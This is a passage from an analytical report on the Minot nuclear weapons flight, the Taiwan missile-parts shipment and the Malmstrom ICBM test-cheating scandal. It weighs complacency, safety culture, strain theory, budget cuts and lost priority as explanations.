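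| Joint Advisory Committee, 1995 | Senior Pentagon leaders | Bomber units' nuclear experience would be "short lived" unless renewed | Nuclear readiness inspections resumed in 1996, half as often as before |
| Air Force document, 1998 | Air Force | Too few people to guard nuclear weapons adequately | Efforts to improve security, centered at Minot |
| Defense Science Board, 1998 | Under secretary for acquisition | Nuclear expertise was losing its value in people's careers | Air Force had just set up a nuclear directorate and was rebuilding its records of who had nuclear experience |
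| Neary and colleagues, 2001 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A "cliff" in staff expertise within five to seven years | Air Force had revived two specialist careers, in munitions and nuclear safety, but had no funded posts for the second |
| Defense Science Board, 2006 | Under secretary for acquisition | Senior attention was "minimal at best", and the weapons complex was falling behind | None that lasted, since the board asked for much the same new assistant secretary in 2008 |

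The forecast by Neary and colleagues is the most impressive because it had a date. It gave a range of five to seven years from December 2001, or the end of 2006 to the end of 2008, which includes both the Minot flight and the discovery of the missile parts in Taiwan. Senior sergeants at Air Combat Command told them that the next generation had less regard for strict standards. One person said of younger munitions staff, "They know what it says in the T.O. and not much more", meaning the technical order, or manual. Others said that inspection teams had only a "thin veneer" of nuclear expertise and were getting worse at identifying the causes of the faults they recorded.

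But the "cliff" referred to officers and civilians at headquarters. Neary and colleagues assumed training in the units was reasonable, and they didn't study maintenance or security in any depth. They got the date and some of the symptoms right, but their work was mostly about a different group of people.

Leaders heeded some of the warnings, at least for a time. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2008 that senior leaders seemed to have received the reports well, but that few of the recommendations had a lasting effect. The Air Staff's nuclear directorate followed this pattern. The Air Force chief of staff created it in response to the decline, and the board saw progress in 1998. Neary and colleagues called the directorate "particularly effective" in 2001. By Stout's account, the Air Staff dissolved it in 2006, the year before the flight.

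This differs from the incubation Turner describes, at least at the top, where Pentagon leaders had the general warning in writing from retired generals and former weapons scientists, who were hardly outsiders. His theory fits better at lower levels. Crews at Minot knew they were hitching up trailers during the check, and Pentagon advisers knew that nuclear experience was running out, but apparently nobody knew both.

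There were also many warnings about other problems. The 1998 Air Force document concerned guards. The 2006 study was largely about aging warheads, the factories that maintain them, and the lack of public agreement on what the warheads were for. None of the passages the Defense Science Board quotes from the three reports mentions looking inside a missile.

### Why leaders might reasonably have ignored them

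The warnings also included reassurance: in 1995, that the bomber units had "pride and high competence"; in 1998, that the operational units were still meeting every readiness requirement; and in 2001, that the staffs' expertise was satisfactory with some exceptions. A secretary of defense running a war could read all this and conclude each year that the problem could wait another year.

Some of the alarms were also false, or at least premature. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2006), another Defense Science Board panel warned in March 2006 that US strategic missile capabilities would soon be extinct without new programs and new experts. Seven years later the Air Force still had 450 ICBMs. Leaders who get many warnings of decline, and see nothing happen after most of them, will learn to discount them, just as crews learn to expect dummies.

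The warnings were also not independent of each other. Welch chaired both the 1998 study and the 2008 inquiry, so some of the neglected advice his panel complained about in 2008 was his own. Neary also served on the 2008 panel. The 1995 and 2001 forecasts hold up well, but five reports from a small circle of insiders are weaker evidence than five independent ones, and a skeptical reader had grounds to treat the warnings as lobbying.

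Leaders had less excuse for not checking. They could have sent someone to the storage area unannounced a few times to count how many crews looked through the window. That would have taken very little effort and wouldn't have required taking a side on the future of deterrence.

### Is complacency only a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, criticized the idea of complacency in a 2004 article, "Human Factors and Folk Models". They argued that the word explains nothing, because people define it with equally vague words, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction. A charge of complacency is also nearly impossible to refute, because anyone who misses a signal that later proves important is judged complacent, and the only evidence is that they missed it.

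Explanations of Minot are often circular. They say the crews missed the warheads because they were complacent, then cite the missed warheads as evidence of complacency. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management found a serious erosion of "focus, expertise, mission readiness, resources, and discipline". Resources and expertise can be measured before an incident, but focus and discipline may be little more than names for what went wrong.

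To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need to measure vigilance separately from the outcome. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed a way to do this for people monitoring automated systems. They pointed out that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. Their test is whether people check less often than the likelihood and seriousness of a fault would justify.

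Weapon crews should look through the window every time, because a mistake could be so serious and looking takes so little effort. An observer could count how often they do. Supervisors could also slip in an exercise missile with an unusual label and see how many crews report it, much as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If complacency is the cause, crews should look less often the longer they have gone without finding anything, and more often after a scare, even when their workload stays the same.

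The Air Force had little of this evidence. One piece from before the flight is that a crew at Minot failed a surprise test in June 2007, but poor training could explain that failure just as well as complacency could.

Inspection results are a poor measure of changes in the units' performance. According to The Washington Times (2009), the Air Force failed five of its 22 surety inspections in 2008, including one at each of the three missile wings, and it was the fourth year since 1992 with at least five failures. But Air Force teams had passed nearly every unit in the months up to April 2008. The wings are unlikely to have become that much worse so suddenly, so most of the change probably came from stricter inspectors.

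Neary and colleagues' 2001 interviews recorded what staff leaders believed before the scandals, and they are evidence against complacency as an explanation. The staff leaders were worried and didn't think a good record made the force safe. One officer said the loss of expertise "will come back to bite us". The people above them may have been complacent and trusted the safety record, but they may equally have been busy with other things and never thought about it.

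The best recorded evidence that officials trusted their procedures comes from after the flight. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by Podvig, said the procedures "have proven to be sound", though they had just failed. Minot's new base commander told the Associated Press that he was ready to guarantee no such breach would happen under him or his successors, according to Kristensen, who calls this "nuclear overconfidence". In February 2008 the US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) judged nuclear surety "sound", though in need of strengthening. It also found that bombers took part in too few nuclear exercises and that earlier reports had already identified many of the 36 problems it listed. Gates was more careful, saying it would be "silly" to expect that such a thing could never happen again.

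### The enemy left and the weapons stayed

Lower vigilance is complacency only if it is lower than it should be, and it was arguably about right. The bombers had stood ready because the Soviet Union might attack, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Even the Defense Science Board, while arguing for more attention in 1998, put the threat of a massive attack "near zero at present". The Pentagon would have wasted its best officers by keeping them focused on a war that was no longer likely.

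This argument is sound about the threat of enemy attack, which determines how ready the force needs to be. But the weapons are also a hazard, because they can do harm through accident, theft or misuse, and that hazard depends on how many there are and how people handle them. The total hazard fell somewhat after 1991, since there were fewer warheads and none on alert bombers, but each remaining warhead was as dangerous as ever. The Defense Science Board makes this point when it writes that the United States has a large stockpile and will have one for a long time, and that these are "the only facts needed" to justify close attention to it.

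The same people were responsible for readiness and safe handling. A crew practicing to load a bomber for war also practiced checking the payload, and inspectors watched it do both. When the Air Force reasonably cut the time it spent on readiness, it also cut practice in safe handling, and there is little sign that anyone asked whether this was wise.

Leaders still paid attention to some hazards. In 1998 the board observed that their focus had moved from the strength of the force toward preventing unauthorized or hasty use. That concern was sensible, but a lock against unauthorized firing can't keep an airman from towing a warhead to the wrong airplane.

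In 2008 the board proposed restoring readiness as well as care, with B-52 squadrons taking turns at a full-time nuclear commitment. Kristensen objected that more exercises mean more handling, and so more chances for something to go wrong. He has a point, because crews who move weapons twice as often will make fewer errors in total only if practice cuts their error rate per movement by more than half. Practice might well do that for crews who rarely handle live weapons, but neither side offers any figures.

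Podvig went further in November 2007, concluding that the proper response was to take nuclear weapons out of operation. He thought the military could tighten procedures and improve training, which it does well, but that it had tried this before and failed. He believed that people take care with weapons when they believe in the mission, and that "short of starting a new Cold War" no reorganization could restore that belief. When a submarine officer objected that the Air Force might have fixed the flaws it had found in 1998, Podvig replied that Minot showed otherwise, and that training can do only so much if handling nuclear weapons is a dead-end career.

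The later trouble in the missile force partly supports Podvig's pessimism. But the submarine crews lost the same enemy at the same time, and the Defense Science Board found in 1998 that their focus had hardly changed. A sense of mission can apparently survive without a likely war if people still do the real job every day, as submarine crews do on patrol and bomber crews did not after 1991. So Podvig is probably right that speeches and new headquarters wouldn't restore the bomber crews' sense of purpose, but probably wrong that only a new Cold War could.

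Retiring weapons creates a hazard because someone has to move them. The missiles that left Minot on August 30, 2007, were being moved for retirement.

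## Safety culture and the cheating at Malmstrom

Complacency explains little of the missile force's trouble after 2008, because by then almost everyone in the force was afraid of making a mistake. Inspectors came constantly, and senior officers closely watched work that junior sergeants used to supervise. Yet launch officers at Malmstrom may have spent two years texting each other the answers to tests of their competence. Safety culture theory seems to fit this case better, because it covers how people treat rules and mistakes as well as how alert they are.

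### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear power industry. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced it in 1986, after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test for which the operators had disabled several safety systems. In 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make it an overriding priority to give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance."

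This defines the culture by its result, so blaming a bad safety culture can be as circular as blaming complacency.

The social psychologist Edgar Schein gave investigators more to look for. He divided an organization's culture into three levels, which Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, an officer's thesis on the cheating, sets out:

- Artifacts are what a visitor can see or hear, such as uniforms, ceremonies and stories. Malmstrom's monthly tests and their scores belong here.
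- Espoused beliefs and values are what members say they believe. The Air Force's official values begin with "Integrity First".
- Basic underlying assumptions are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they reject any challenge to them. Many missileers assumed that a single error could end a career.

Schein advised looking for places where behavior contradicts the official values, because members often can't see the contradiction themselves.

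James Reason argued in 1997 that a safe organization needs, among other things, a reporting culture, in which people admit errors and near misses; a just culture, in which they trust managers to forgive honest errors and punish reckless or knowing violations; and a learning culture, in which the organization changes in response to those reports. His version of safety culture is easier to check, because an outsider can count the reports and find out what happened to the people who made them.

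Lieutenant General Holmes's investigators analyzed the Malmstrom cheating with Reason's model of human error, according to Fujii-Takamoto. In this model, senior managers' decisions create latent conditions, such as understaffing or unrealistic targets, which shape daily work and make errors and violations more likely. An error or violation causes harm when it gets past every layer of defense. Investigators work backward from what someone did to what about the job encouraged it, and then to who set up the job that way. At Malmstrom, they could trace the cheating from the text messages to the career value of a perfect score, and then to the commanders who gave scores that value.

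Fujii-Takamoto objects that the investigators left out the strategic background, which he describes as nearly 25 years of "benign neglect" of the ICBM force. But they could have used Reason's model to go back to 1991, so his objection is to how far they took the model. A bigger difficulty is that Reason designed the model for accidents, which nobody intends. He allowed for deliberate violations, but mostly shortcuts that people take to get a job done.

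The tests at Malmstrom were a safeguard, because commanders used them to find out which officers didn't know a procedure. Officers who shared answers hid what they didn't know, and one wrong answer could have spread to everyone who copied it. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, nevertheless insisted that the cheating had never endangered the weapons.

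### How the officers shared answers

Wilson said that four officers were at the center of the ring and sent test material to others by phone, as text or photographs. One message included a picture of a classified answer. Three of the four were also suspects in the drug investigation that had uncovered the cheating. Data from the officers' phones pointed to possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. The Air Force had first announced a period of two months. Some officers had cheated once and others many times.

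Holmes's team reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks them down:

| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received answers | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but didn't get them | 3 |
| Knew of the cheating and didn't report it | 5 |

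Of the 79 officers, 67 had received answers and only five were pure bystanders. This is worse than it looked in January, when the Air Force suspected only about 40 of 92 officers of actually cheating, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*. The 30 who only received answers are the hardest to judge, since they may not have asked for them, but they had a duty to report it and apparently none did. Malmstrom had roughly 200 missileers, so the 79 were about 40 percent of them.

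Other totals circulate because the investigation kept growing and because people were counting different things:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 34 | Suspects on January 15, 2014 |
| 92 | Suspects on January 30 |
| 98 | Cases at the time of Holmes's report, of which his team reviewed 88 |
| 100 | Everyone under suspicion by March 27, including nine officers the Air Force then cleared |

News reports often give a figure of 91, which is confusing because it can be either 100 minus the nine cleared officers or 100 minus nine officers whose cases stayed with the criminal investigators. Fujii-Takamoto gives 89, which is probably 98 minus the nine cleared.

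### A pass mark of 90 and a demand for 100

Missileers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 percent, so an officer could get three questions wrong and still pass. Wilson said that none of the officers who cheated had needed help to pass. An early retest supports him. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, 97 of the first 100 officers to retake the test in January passed, in line with the historical average. The retest isn't conclusive, because the Air Force had already suspended the 34 original suspects, who were probably not among the 100.

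The officers cheated to get perfect scores. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that in some cases commanders had based promotions on test scores alone.

A short calculation shows how different the two standards are. Suppose that an officer answers each question correctly 98 percent of the time, and that one slip doesn't make another more likely. On a 30-question test, this officer has a 99.7 percent chance of passing. The chance of a perfect score is

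0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55,

and the chance of three perfect scores in a month is about 16 percent. A year of tests has about 1,080 questions, so the chance of a perfect year is

0.98¹⁰⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0000000003,

or about 1 in 3 billion. Even an officer who got 99.9 percent of the questions right would have a perfect year only about one time in three. Commanders who saw long runs of perfect scores should probably have been suspicious.

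High scores also helped missileers reduce their time on alert. After the scandal, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel asked outside reviewers to examine all the nuclear forces. They reported that a missileer who became an instructor went from eight alert shifts a month to two (Department of Defense, 2014). Missile crews therefore worked to excel so that they could spend fewer shifts on alert. Pilots had the opposite incentive because they needed flying hours to advance. A B-52 copilot needed 600 hours before becoming an aircraft commander.

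### What the investigators found in the culture

Holmes's team visited all three missile wings and the training school at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Its main findings on culture come down to six points, of which Wilson presented the first five at the briefing:

1. A demand for zero defects lay behind the commanders' micromanagement and constant testing. Wilson called the goal of eliminating all human error unrealistic, and unnecessary in a system with backups, standard procedures and two-person crews.
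2. They cared more about monthly test scores than about performance in the field.
3. Airmen believed that any error would come to the attention of senior officers and might end their careers, so they hid their weaknesses when they should have been correcting them.
4. Squadrons had too few mid-level officers, which left a gap between the commanders and the young crews.
5. Training had turned into evaluation, so crews had nowhere to make mistakes safely.
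6. Commanders sent mixed messages about integrity. They pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of helping crew members who might fall short.

The last point is the most damaging, and the evidence for it comes from the missileers. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, 60.2 percent of the officers in the investigators' survey agreed at least somewhat that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behavior, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer. Instructors at Vandenberg had "conditioned" trainees to "expect help on tests" at their first base. One crew member told the investigators that cheating had gone on for years while leaders pretended it wasn't happening.

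The investigators nevertheless concluded that no commander had known about the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom. The survey doesn't contradict this, because "improper behavior" could mean something much less serious than texting answers, and a lieutenant may be wrong about what his commander knows. But if most of the crews thought their commanders knew, they had little reason to expect trouble for sharing answers, or thanks for reporting others who did.

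The Air Force removed nine of Malmstrom's leaders, almost the whole operational chain of command, and the wing commander resigned. Wilson said they should have known what their crews were doing. Reporters found this hard to reconcile with his complaint that commanders micromanaged. He answered that a good commander walks around and knows what is happening without directing every action. The distinction is fair, and it suggests that these commanders knew much more about their crews' scores than about the crews themselves.

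Malmstrom did badly on each of Reason's measures. Officers hid their weaknesses, and nobody reported the cheating. Officers expected punishment for honest mistakes, and James said the system "feels very punitive", according to Air and Space Forces Magazine. Their superiors used the tests more to rank them than to teach them.

### How the repair fed the next failure

Many of these pressures came from the Air Force's response to Minot. Before 2007, inspectors had passed units whose crews took shortcuts. In 2008 the Defense Science Board asked for a "no defects" culture and tougher inspections, and the Air Force adopted both.

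The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) found that this had worked. The board put the risk of another unauthorized transfer of a weapon at "near zero" and found the crews professional and disciplined. But it judged that the inspections had become counterproductive and were creating an "unrealistic zero-risk mindset". It counted the days that inspections, exercises and official visits took up at Minot, in categories that overlap because several events often fell on the same day.

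| Period | Major inspection or congressional visit | Major exercise or headquarters visit | Lesser event | Nothing scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 190 days | 98 days | 72 days | 69 days |
| 2009 | 204 days | 192 days | 73 days | 65 days |
| January to August 2010 | 168 days | 114 days | 75 days | 25 days |

In 2009 Minot had far fewer empty days than the 114 or so weekend days and federal holidays in a normal year. Minot was unusually busy because it had two wings, but the board found a similar burden at Barksdale and in Europe.

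Inspection teams had also grown. In Europe, 80 or 90 inspectors might visit a unit of fewer than 150 people, and eight or ten of them might watch two technicians do one job. Technicians complained that inspectors who missed a step because they were chatting would assume that nobody had done it. At least one unit had failed an inspection that way.

Some generals told the board that they would have to "inspect in" quality until the old culture returned. The board thought the culture had mostly returned, and that constant inspection was making the crews think their leaders didn't trust them. It advised going back to one surety inspection and one readiness inspection every 18 months.

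The Defense Science Board reviewed the Air Force's nuclear enterprise again in 2012. Its *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013), published months before the cheating scandal, reported better morale and fewer outside inspections. But units were filling the free days with their own exercises, some of them to prepare for bigger exercises that prepared for inspections. The board described a "conditioned culture", in which people kept up burdensome habits after the need for them had passed.

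The worst case was the Personnel Reliability Program, which is meant to ensure that people who work with nuclear weapons are fit to do so. At one base, inspectors recorded a major finding because the stickers on some files were 1.5 inches instead of 2 inches.

The board's 2013 review called the force "professional, disciplined, committed" after visits between August and December 2012. By then, officers at Malmstrom had probably been sharing answers for most of a year or longer. The board had twice identified the pressure for perfection before anyone knew of the scandal, so nobody can dismiss that diagnosis as hindsight. But it missed that the pressure was contributing to cheating. Visits in which officers describe their work to outside experts are probably a poor way to detect it.

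Hagel's reviewers put the argument most strongly in their June 2014 Department of Defense review, writing that "Micro-perfection generates macro-risk to the mission." They explain that after each embarrassing error, headquarters add another procedure so that it can never recur. The procedures pile up at the wing, whose commander can't comply with all of them. People then focus on avoiding small errors, which leaves less time for the work that matters. If the wing fails an inspection, it gets more inspections.

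The reviewers also found that fear had become self-sustaining. The Pentagon had dropped most of the excessive record-keeping in the reliability program, but the reviewers couldn't find a single commander who had told his people to stop. Most commanders admitted they kept it up to protect themselves from inspectors.

These reviews are less independent than they look, because General Welch chaired the board's inquiries in 2008, 2011 and 2013 and co-led the 2014 review, so he was partly reporting on the effects of his own advice. He and his colleagues maintained that the crackdown was right at first but went on too long. It might also have been too broad from the start. Zero defects is a sensible standard for checking inside a missile before moving it, but much less is at stake in the size of a sticker or the 30th question on a monthly quiz.

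The crackdown probably didn't start the cheating, either. One missileer told the investigators, "Our squadron leadership was just another generation of cheaters." Missile squadron commanders are lieutenant colonels, who would mostly have been lieutenants in the 1990s. If he was right, officers were sharing answers long before crew members at Minot towed the wrong pylon in 2007. The crackdown after 2008 would then have made the consequences of an honest mistake worse for officers who were already used to helping each other on tests.

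### Normalization or misconduct under strain?

The cheating clearly meets only two of the four conditions for normalization of deviance. The Air Force had a rule against sharing answers, and officers broke it repeatedly without visible harm. But they didn't openly and in good faith decide that sharing answers was acceptable. They used private phones, and nobody seems to have defended the practice to a superior. Sending a photograph of a classified answer looks like an escalation, but the public accounts don't give the order of events, so it is unclear whether each departure became the baseline for the next.

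Wilson said that some officers believed they were helping somebody, but they may still have known they were breaking a rule. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza pointed out in 1957 that people who still accept a rule often excuse breaking it, for example by appealing to loyalty to their friends. NASA's engineers needed no such excuse, because they didn't think they were breaking a rule.

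Robert Merton's strain theory fits the texting better. In his 1938 essay "Social Structure and Anomie", Merton argued that people come under strain when society urges everyone toward a goal but doesn't give everyone legitimate means of reaching it. Some give up on the goal, some follow the rules without hoping for much, and some, whom he called "innovators", pursue the goal by illegitimate means. The goal at Malmstrom was a perfect score month after month, which hardly anyone could reach honestly. Officers who texted answers were innovators in Merton's sense.

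Fox News also mentions a RAND study that found burnout among members of the missile force and heightened levels of misconduct such as spousal abuse. This is another reason for caution, because the pursuit of perfect test scores doesn't explain spousal abuse, and stress in the missile force evidently extended beyond the tests.

Vaughan would probably class the cheating as misconduct rather than normalization of deviance. In her 1999 article "The Dark Side of Organizations", she separates mistakes, such as the decision to launch Challenger, from misconduct, in which people break rules in the course of their work to further the organization's goals. She traces misconduct to competitive pressure, opportunities within the organization, and weak enforcement. At Malmstrom, officers were under pressure to score well, four people could use phones to send answers to dozens of others, and commanders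 didn't look for cheating. Her definition of misconduct fits imperfectly because the officers were mainly helping their own careers, though their scores also made their squadrons look good.

The tolerated help looks much more like normalization. Instructors apparently told trainees about it, so it was fairly open, and new officers would have learned it as part of the job. The investigators wrote that the leaders' behavior "blurs the line between acceptable help and unacceptable cheating". Tony Carr, a retired officer quoted in the Observer-Reporter, noted that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants and were "probably not pioneers". A squadron may have come to accept a hint before a test through normalization, and some officers may then have gone on to send the whole answer because of strain. Evidence is missing on when the help began and what it consisted of.

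*Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College, describes a comparable practice in the Army, where officers routinely certified training that hadn't happened. Wong had found in 2002 that Army rules required company commanders to complete 297 days of training in 256 available days. Commanders couldn't comply, so they reported that they had. Officers called this "checking the box" or "pencil-whipping", and many bristled at the suggestion that it was dishonest. Wong and Gerras concluded that officers had become "ethically numb".

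False reporting in the Army is closer to normalization of deviance than the cheating at Malmstrom was. Superiors knew that the reports couldn't all be true and kept asking for them, and officers had harmless-sounding names for what they did. The Army's demands were also impossible to meet, whereas a missileer could always take the test honestly, score 95 and pass, though this put him at a disadvantage. The commanders of the nuclear wings had more directives than they could follow, so their position was more like that of the Army's company commanders than the missileers' was.

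### Does culture excuse the officers?

The obvious objection is that the officers knew cheating was wrong and chose to do it. At the briefing, a reporter told Wilson that his talk of perfectionism sounded "almost like an excuse". Hagel's reviewers, who blamed the testing system as much as anyone, still wrote that the conditions "do not justify cheating". Every missileer at Malmstrom faced the same tests, and investigators found no proof against more than half of them, so pressure alone can't have been enough to cause the cheating.

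Wilson partly took this view. He said that 99.5 percent of his command did its work with excellence, and that the scandal probably wouldn't have happened without the four officers at the center. His percentage is misleading because it refers to more than 25,000 people, including guards and mechanics who never took these tests. About 40 percent of the people who took them at Malmstrom were proven offenders. That is too many to blame on bad character, unless the Air Force was selecting people prone to cheating.

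His point about the four officers is better. If the testing system caused the cheating, officers at Minot and F.E. Warren should have cheated too, because all three wings had much the same tests and pressures. The Air Force found no evidence that they did, which favors the explanation that a few individuals were responsible. But it investigated those two bases less thoroughly. Agents had searched phones at Malmstrom, while at the other bases the Air Force asked officers whether they knew of any cheating. Admitting that they did could have ended their careers, and nobody at Malmstrom had volunteered the information either.

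Fujii-Takamoto goes to the other extreme and blames the organization rather than the individuals. He relies partly on the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students who played guards soon mistreated students who played prisoners. The experiment is weak support because the experimenters had coached the guards in how to behave, as the historian Thibault Le Texier showed in 2019.

Reason's idea of a just culture avoids this choice because it requires managers both to punish knowing violations and to protect people who make honest errors. Malmstrom did nearly the opposite. An officer who honestly scored 93 risked his career, while one who copied the answers and scored 100 improved it, as long as nobody found the answers on his phone. To correct this, the Air Force had to discipline the cheats and ensure that an honest 93 did not endanger an officer's career.

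The 79 officers faced penalties ranging from letters of counseling to possible courts-martial. The Air Force also began to record only whether an officer had passed or failed, and planned to evaluate crews every 17 months, as it does with pilots, partly by watching them at work in the launch control centers. If strain was the main cause, the new grading should have removed most of the reason to cheat. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reported real grounds for believing that the culture was changing, but mainly because the Pentagon was spending significant money on the missile force after two decades of neglect.

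## Budget cuts, failed leadership and lost priority as rival explanations

Three explanations of the scandals compete with the organizational theories of Vaughan and Dekker. All three are simpler, and each has some good evidence behind it. The first is that a lack of money may have caused the trouble, since new money may have helped to repair the missile force after 2014. Drift and a bad safety culture would then be side effects of a small budget. The other two challenge the organizational theories in the same way, one by blaming the people in charge and the other by blaming the low priority of nuclear weapons after the Cold War.

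### Money and people

James Schlesinger's Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management made the strongest case for budget cuts as an explanation. The budget category for strategic forces was cut by 65 percent between 1990 and 2007, far more than other parts of the defense budget. In 2005, the Air Force also offered to give up about 40,000 posts over several years and spend the savings on new equipment. According to the task force, Air Force leaders made the personnel cuts in a way that severely affected the nuclear forces. In one munitions flight, the number of authorized posts for maintaining nuclear weapons fell from 94 to 33. The retirement of a weapon accounted for part of that reduction, but the Air Force's manpower agency later concluded that the flight had lost too many posts.

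A bomber wing commander told the task force that his maintenance section was "not mission capable", and his wing flew 20 percent fewer training flights than the Air Force required. Staffing reports understated the shortage of airmen because they counted those deployed overseas as still filling their posts at home.

Whether the cuts were disproportionate depends on what spending is compared with. The limit of 2,200 deployed warheads for 2012 was about 76 percent below the total of the late 1980s. Spending fell by less than that, so spending per warhead rose by more than 40 percent. But the Air Force kept 13 of its 20 types of nuclear aircraft, missiles and warheads, so spending per type fell by nearly half. Spending per type is probably more relevant, since each type needs its own manuals, spare parts and trained people, however few weapons there are. Both ratios are rough because the budget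 category also includes some nonnuclear forces.

Darren Ruch, an Air National Guard lieutenant who wrote about the Minot flight for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the Air Force's nuclear deterrence operations in 2012, after the reforms, at about 23,000 people and $5.2 billion, just over 3 percent of the service's budget. His figures and the task force's cover different things, so they don't show how much of the earlier cut the Air Force had reversed.

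The budget explanation fits the Taiwan case best. In 1995 the Pentagon closed the logistics center in San Antonio that had managed the Air Force's nuclear parts, and divided its work among six other organizations. About 12,000 nuclear-related items, including the nose-cone assemblies, went into the supply system for ordinary goods. The task force found that nobody had adequately assessed the risk.

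*The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) describes how staff at F.E. Warren sent four of the assemblies to a warehouse in Utah in 2005 without properly marking the container. The warehouse staff shelved it with unclassified goods and never opened it. When a scanner failed to read the barcode, they picked a stock number that belonged to a helicopter battery. Taiwan reported the error in January 2007, and the US government took another fourteen months to acknowledge it.

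Without the reorganization, the assemblies would probably never have been in that warehouse. But several people also skipped steps that would have taken a few minutes.

The budget explanation is much weaker for the Minot flight. Looking through a window with a flashlight costs almost nothing, and the crew that found the warheads at Barksdale belonged to the same underfunded force. The explanation is weaker still for the cheating, because a shortage of spare parts does not explain why a lieutenant would text test answers. Shabby surroundings may have affected morale, though. Fujii-Takamoto reports that missileers worked among years of accumulated dirt and dust, and that minor faults sometimes went unrepaired for years.

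Budget cuts may have contributed to the failures at Minot indirectly, by changing who was in charge. As the Air Force shrank, it replaced specialist officers with generalists who could fill a wider range of jobs. Munitions officers told Spencer and colleagues that commanders with deep knowledge of munitions would probably not have let crews store live and inert missiles together, or let one inexperienced airman pass on the whole maintenance schedule.

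### Leaders at the top and in the squadrons

Gates held senior leaders responsible because they could have seen the problems and didn't fix them. Schlesinger's task force faulted them for devaluing nuclear weapons after the Cold War and for not anticipating the consequences.

The task force also had some direct experience of these leaders. One commander told its members that it was a "shock" to learn that people weren't following technical orders. This reaction surprised them, because commanders' own staffs and inspectors regularly checked whether people followed the orders. During the inquiry, someone mishandled code components for ICBMs. No Air Force leader told the task force about it, even privately, and its members learned of it from the press. By then, the Minot and Taiwan investigations had been over for months.

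The Navy seems to have been stricter with its commanders than the Air Force. According to Spencer and colleagues, it fired commanders at its missile facility in Bangor, Washington, in 2003 after someone left a ladder in a submarine's missile tube, an incident that got only minor press coverage. The Air Force wrote "No press interest anticipated" in its first report on the Minot flight.

Ruch argues that blaming generals is mistaken because every error in August 2007 happened at squadron level or below, among sergeants and junior officers. When the Air Force revised its nuclear doctrine in 2010, it included nothing about leadership below the national level. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell had similarly blamed a "unit-level leadership and discipline breakdown" at the two bases when he spoke to the Senate in 2008.

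Ruch is right about where the errors happened, but that doesn't explain why they happened. He describes the failed inspections as independent, but the crews shared the same wrong information and relied on each other. Crews at two bases had also picked up similar shortcuts, which suggests a cause above the level of any one squadron. His remedy looks weak too, since a passage in a doctrine manual is unlikely to change people who don't follow a checklist.

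According to Spencer and colleagues, at a meeting in the spring of 2007, Minot's bomb wing identified the possibility that someone could mistake a nuclear warhead for a nonnuclear one. Staff dismissed it because they believed there were too many safeguards for that to happen. This would be the clearest sign of complacency at Minot before the flight, and also a failure of leadership. But Spencer and colleagues don't say who raised the issue or who told them about it.

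### The loss of priority after 1991

Schlesinger's task force mainly concluded that the Air Force had stopped treating the nuclear mission as important and that nobody was left to defend it. It described five trends: nuclear forces became part of organizations with other main jobs, conventional operations got overwhelming emphasis, the people who dealt with nuclear weapons every day held lower ranks, the mission and its people lost standing, and no single command argued for their budget.

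Plenty of evidence shows that the nuclear mission lost priority in the Air Force. General Merrill McPeak, the chief of staff who broke up Strategic Air Command, called the triad "overinsurance" in 1991 and the B-52 a "sunset system" in 1993. In 1992 a new bomber crew flew twelve training missions, ten of them nuclear. By 2006 crews commonly arrived at their units certified only for conventional combat. The Air Force had not held a large exercise of its whole nuclear capability since 1995.

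Careers also suffered. Between 2000 and 2007, promotion rates for bomber navigators with nuclear experience were 4 to 14 percent below the Air Force average. Promotion boards could see who had deployed overseas, and people in key nuclear jobs at home often couldn't deploy. After the September 11 attacks, according to Spencer and colleagues, commanders told troops at nuclear bases that they were in a "sunset business" and weren't contributing to the fight that mattered.

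Lost priority is the most basic of the three explanations because it accounts for much of the other two. It suggests why the cuts fell so heavily on nuclear units and why capable generals spent so little time on them. Its weakness is that people can infer low priority from any failure after it happens. Promotion rates and training flights are useful evidence of priority because anyone could have counted them before 2007.

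### Four comparisons

All of these explanations fit the Minot flight reasonably well, so that case isn't evidence for any one over the others. They differ more on why one force, period, service or rule went wrong and another didn't.

In 2007 the bomber force had neglected its nuclear work, but the Defense Science Board found that the ICBM wings were tightly focused on theirs and that the submarine force had changed little at the operating level. Lost priority predicts this difference well if it means competition from another job, because bombers had conventional wars to fight while missile crews and ballistic missile submarines had only their nuclear mission. Drift also predicts it, since uncorrected shortcuts should spread where people rarely do the real job.

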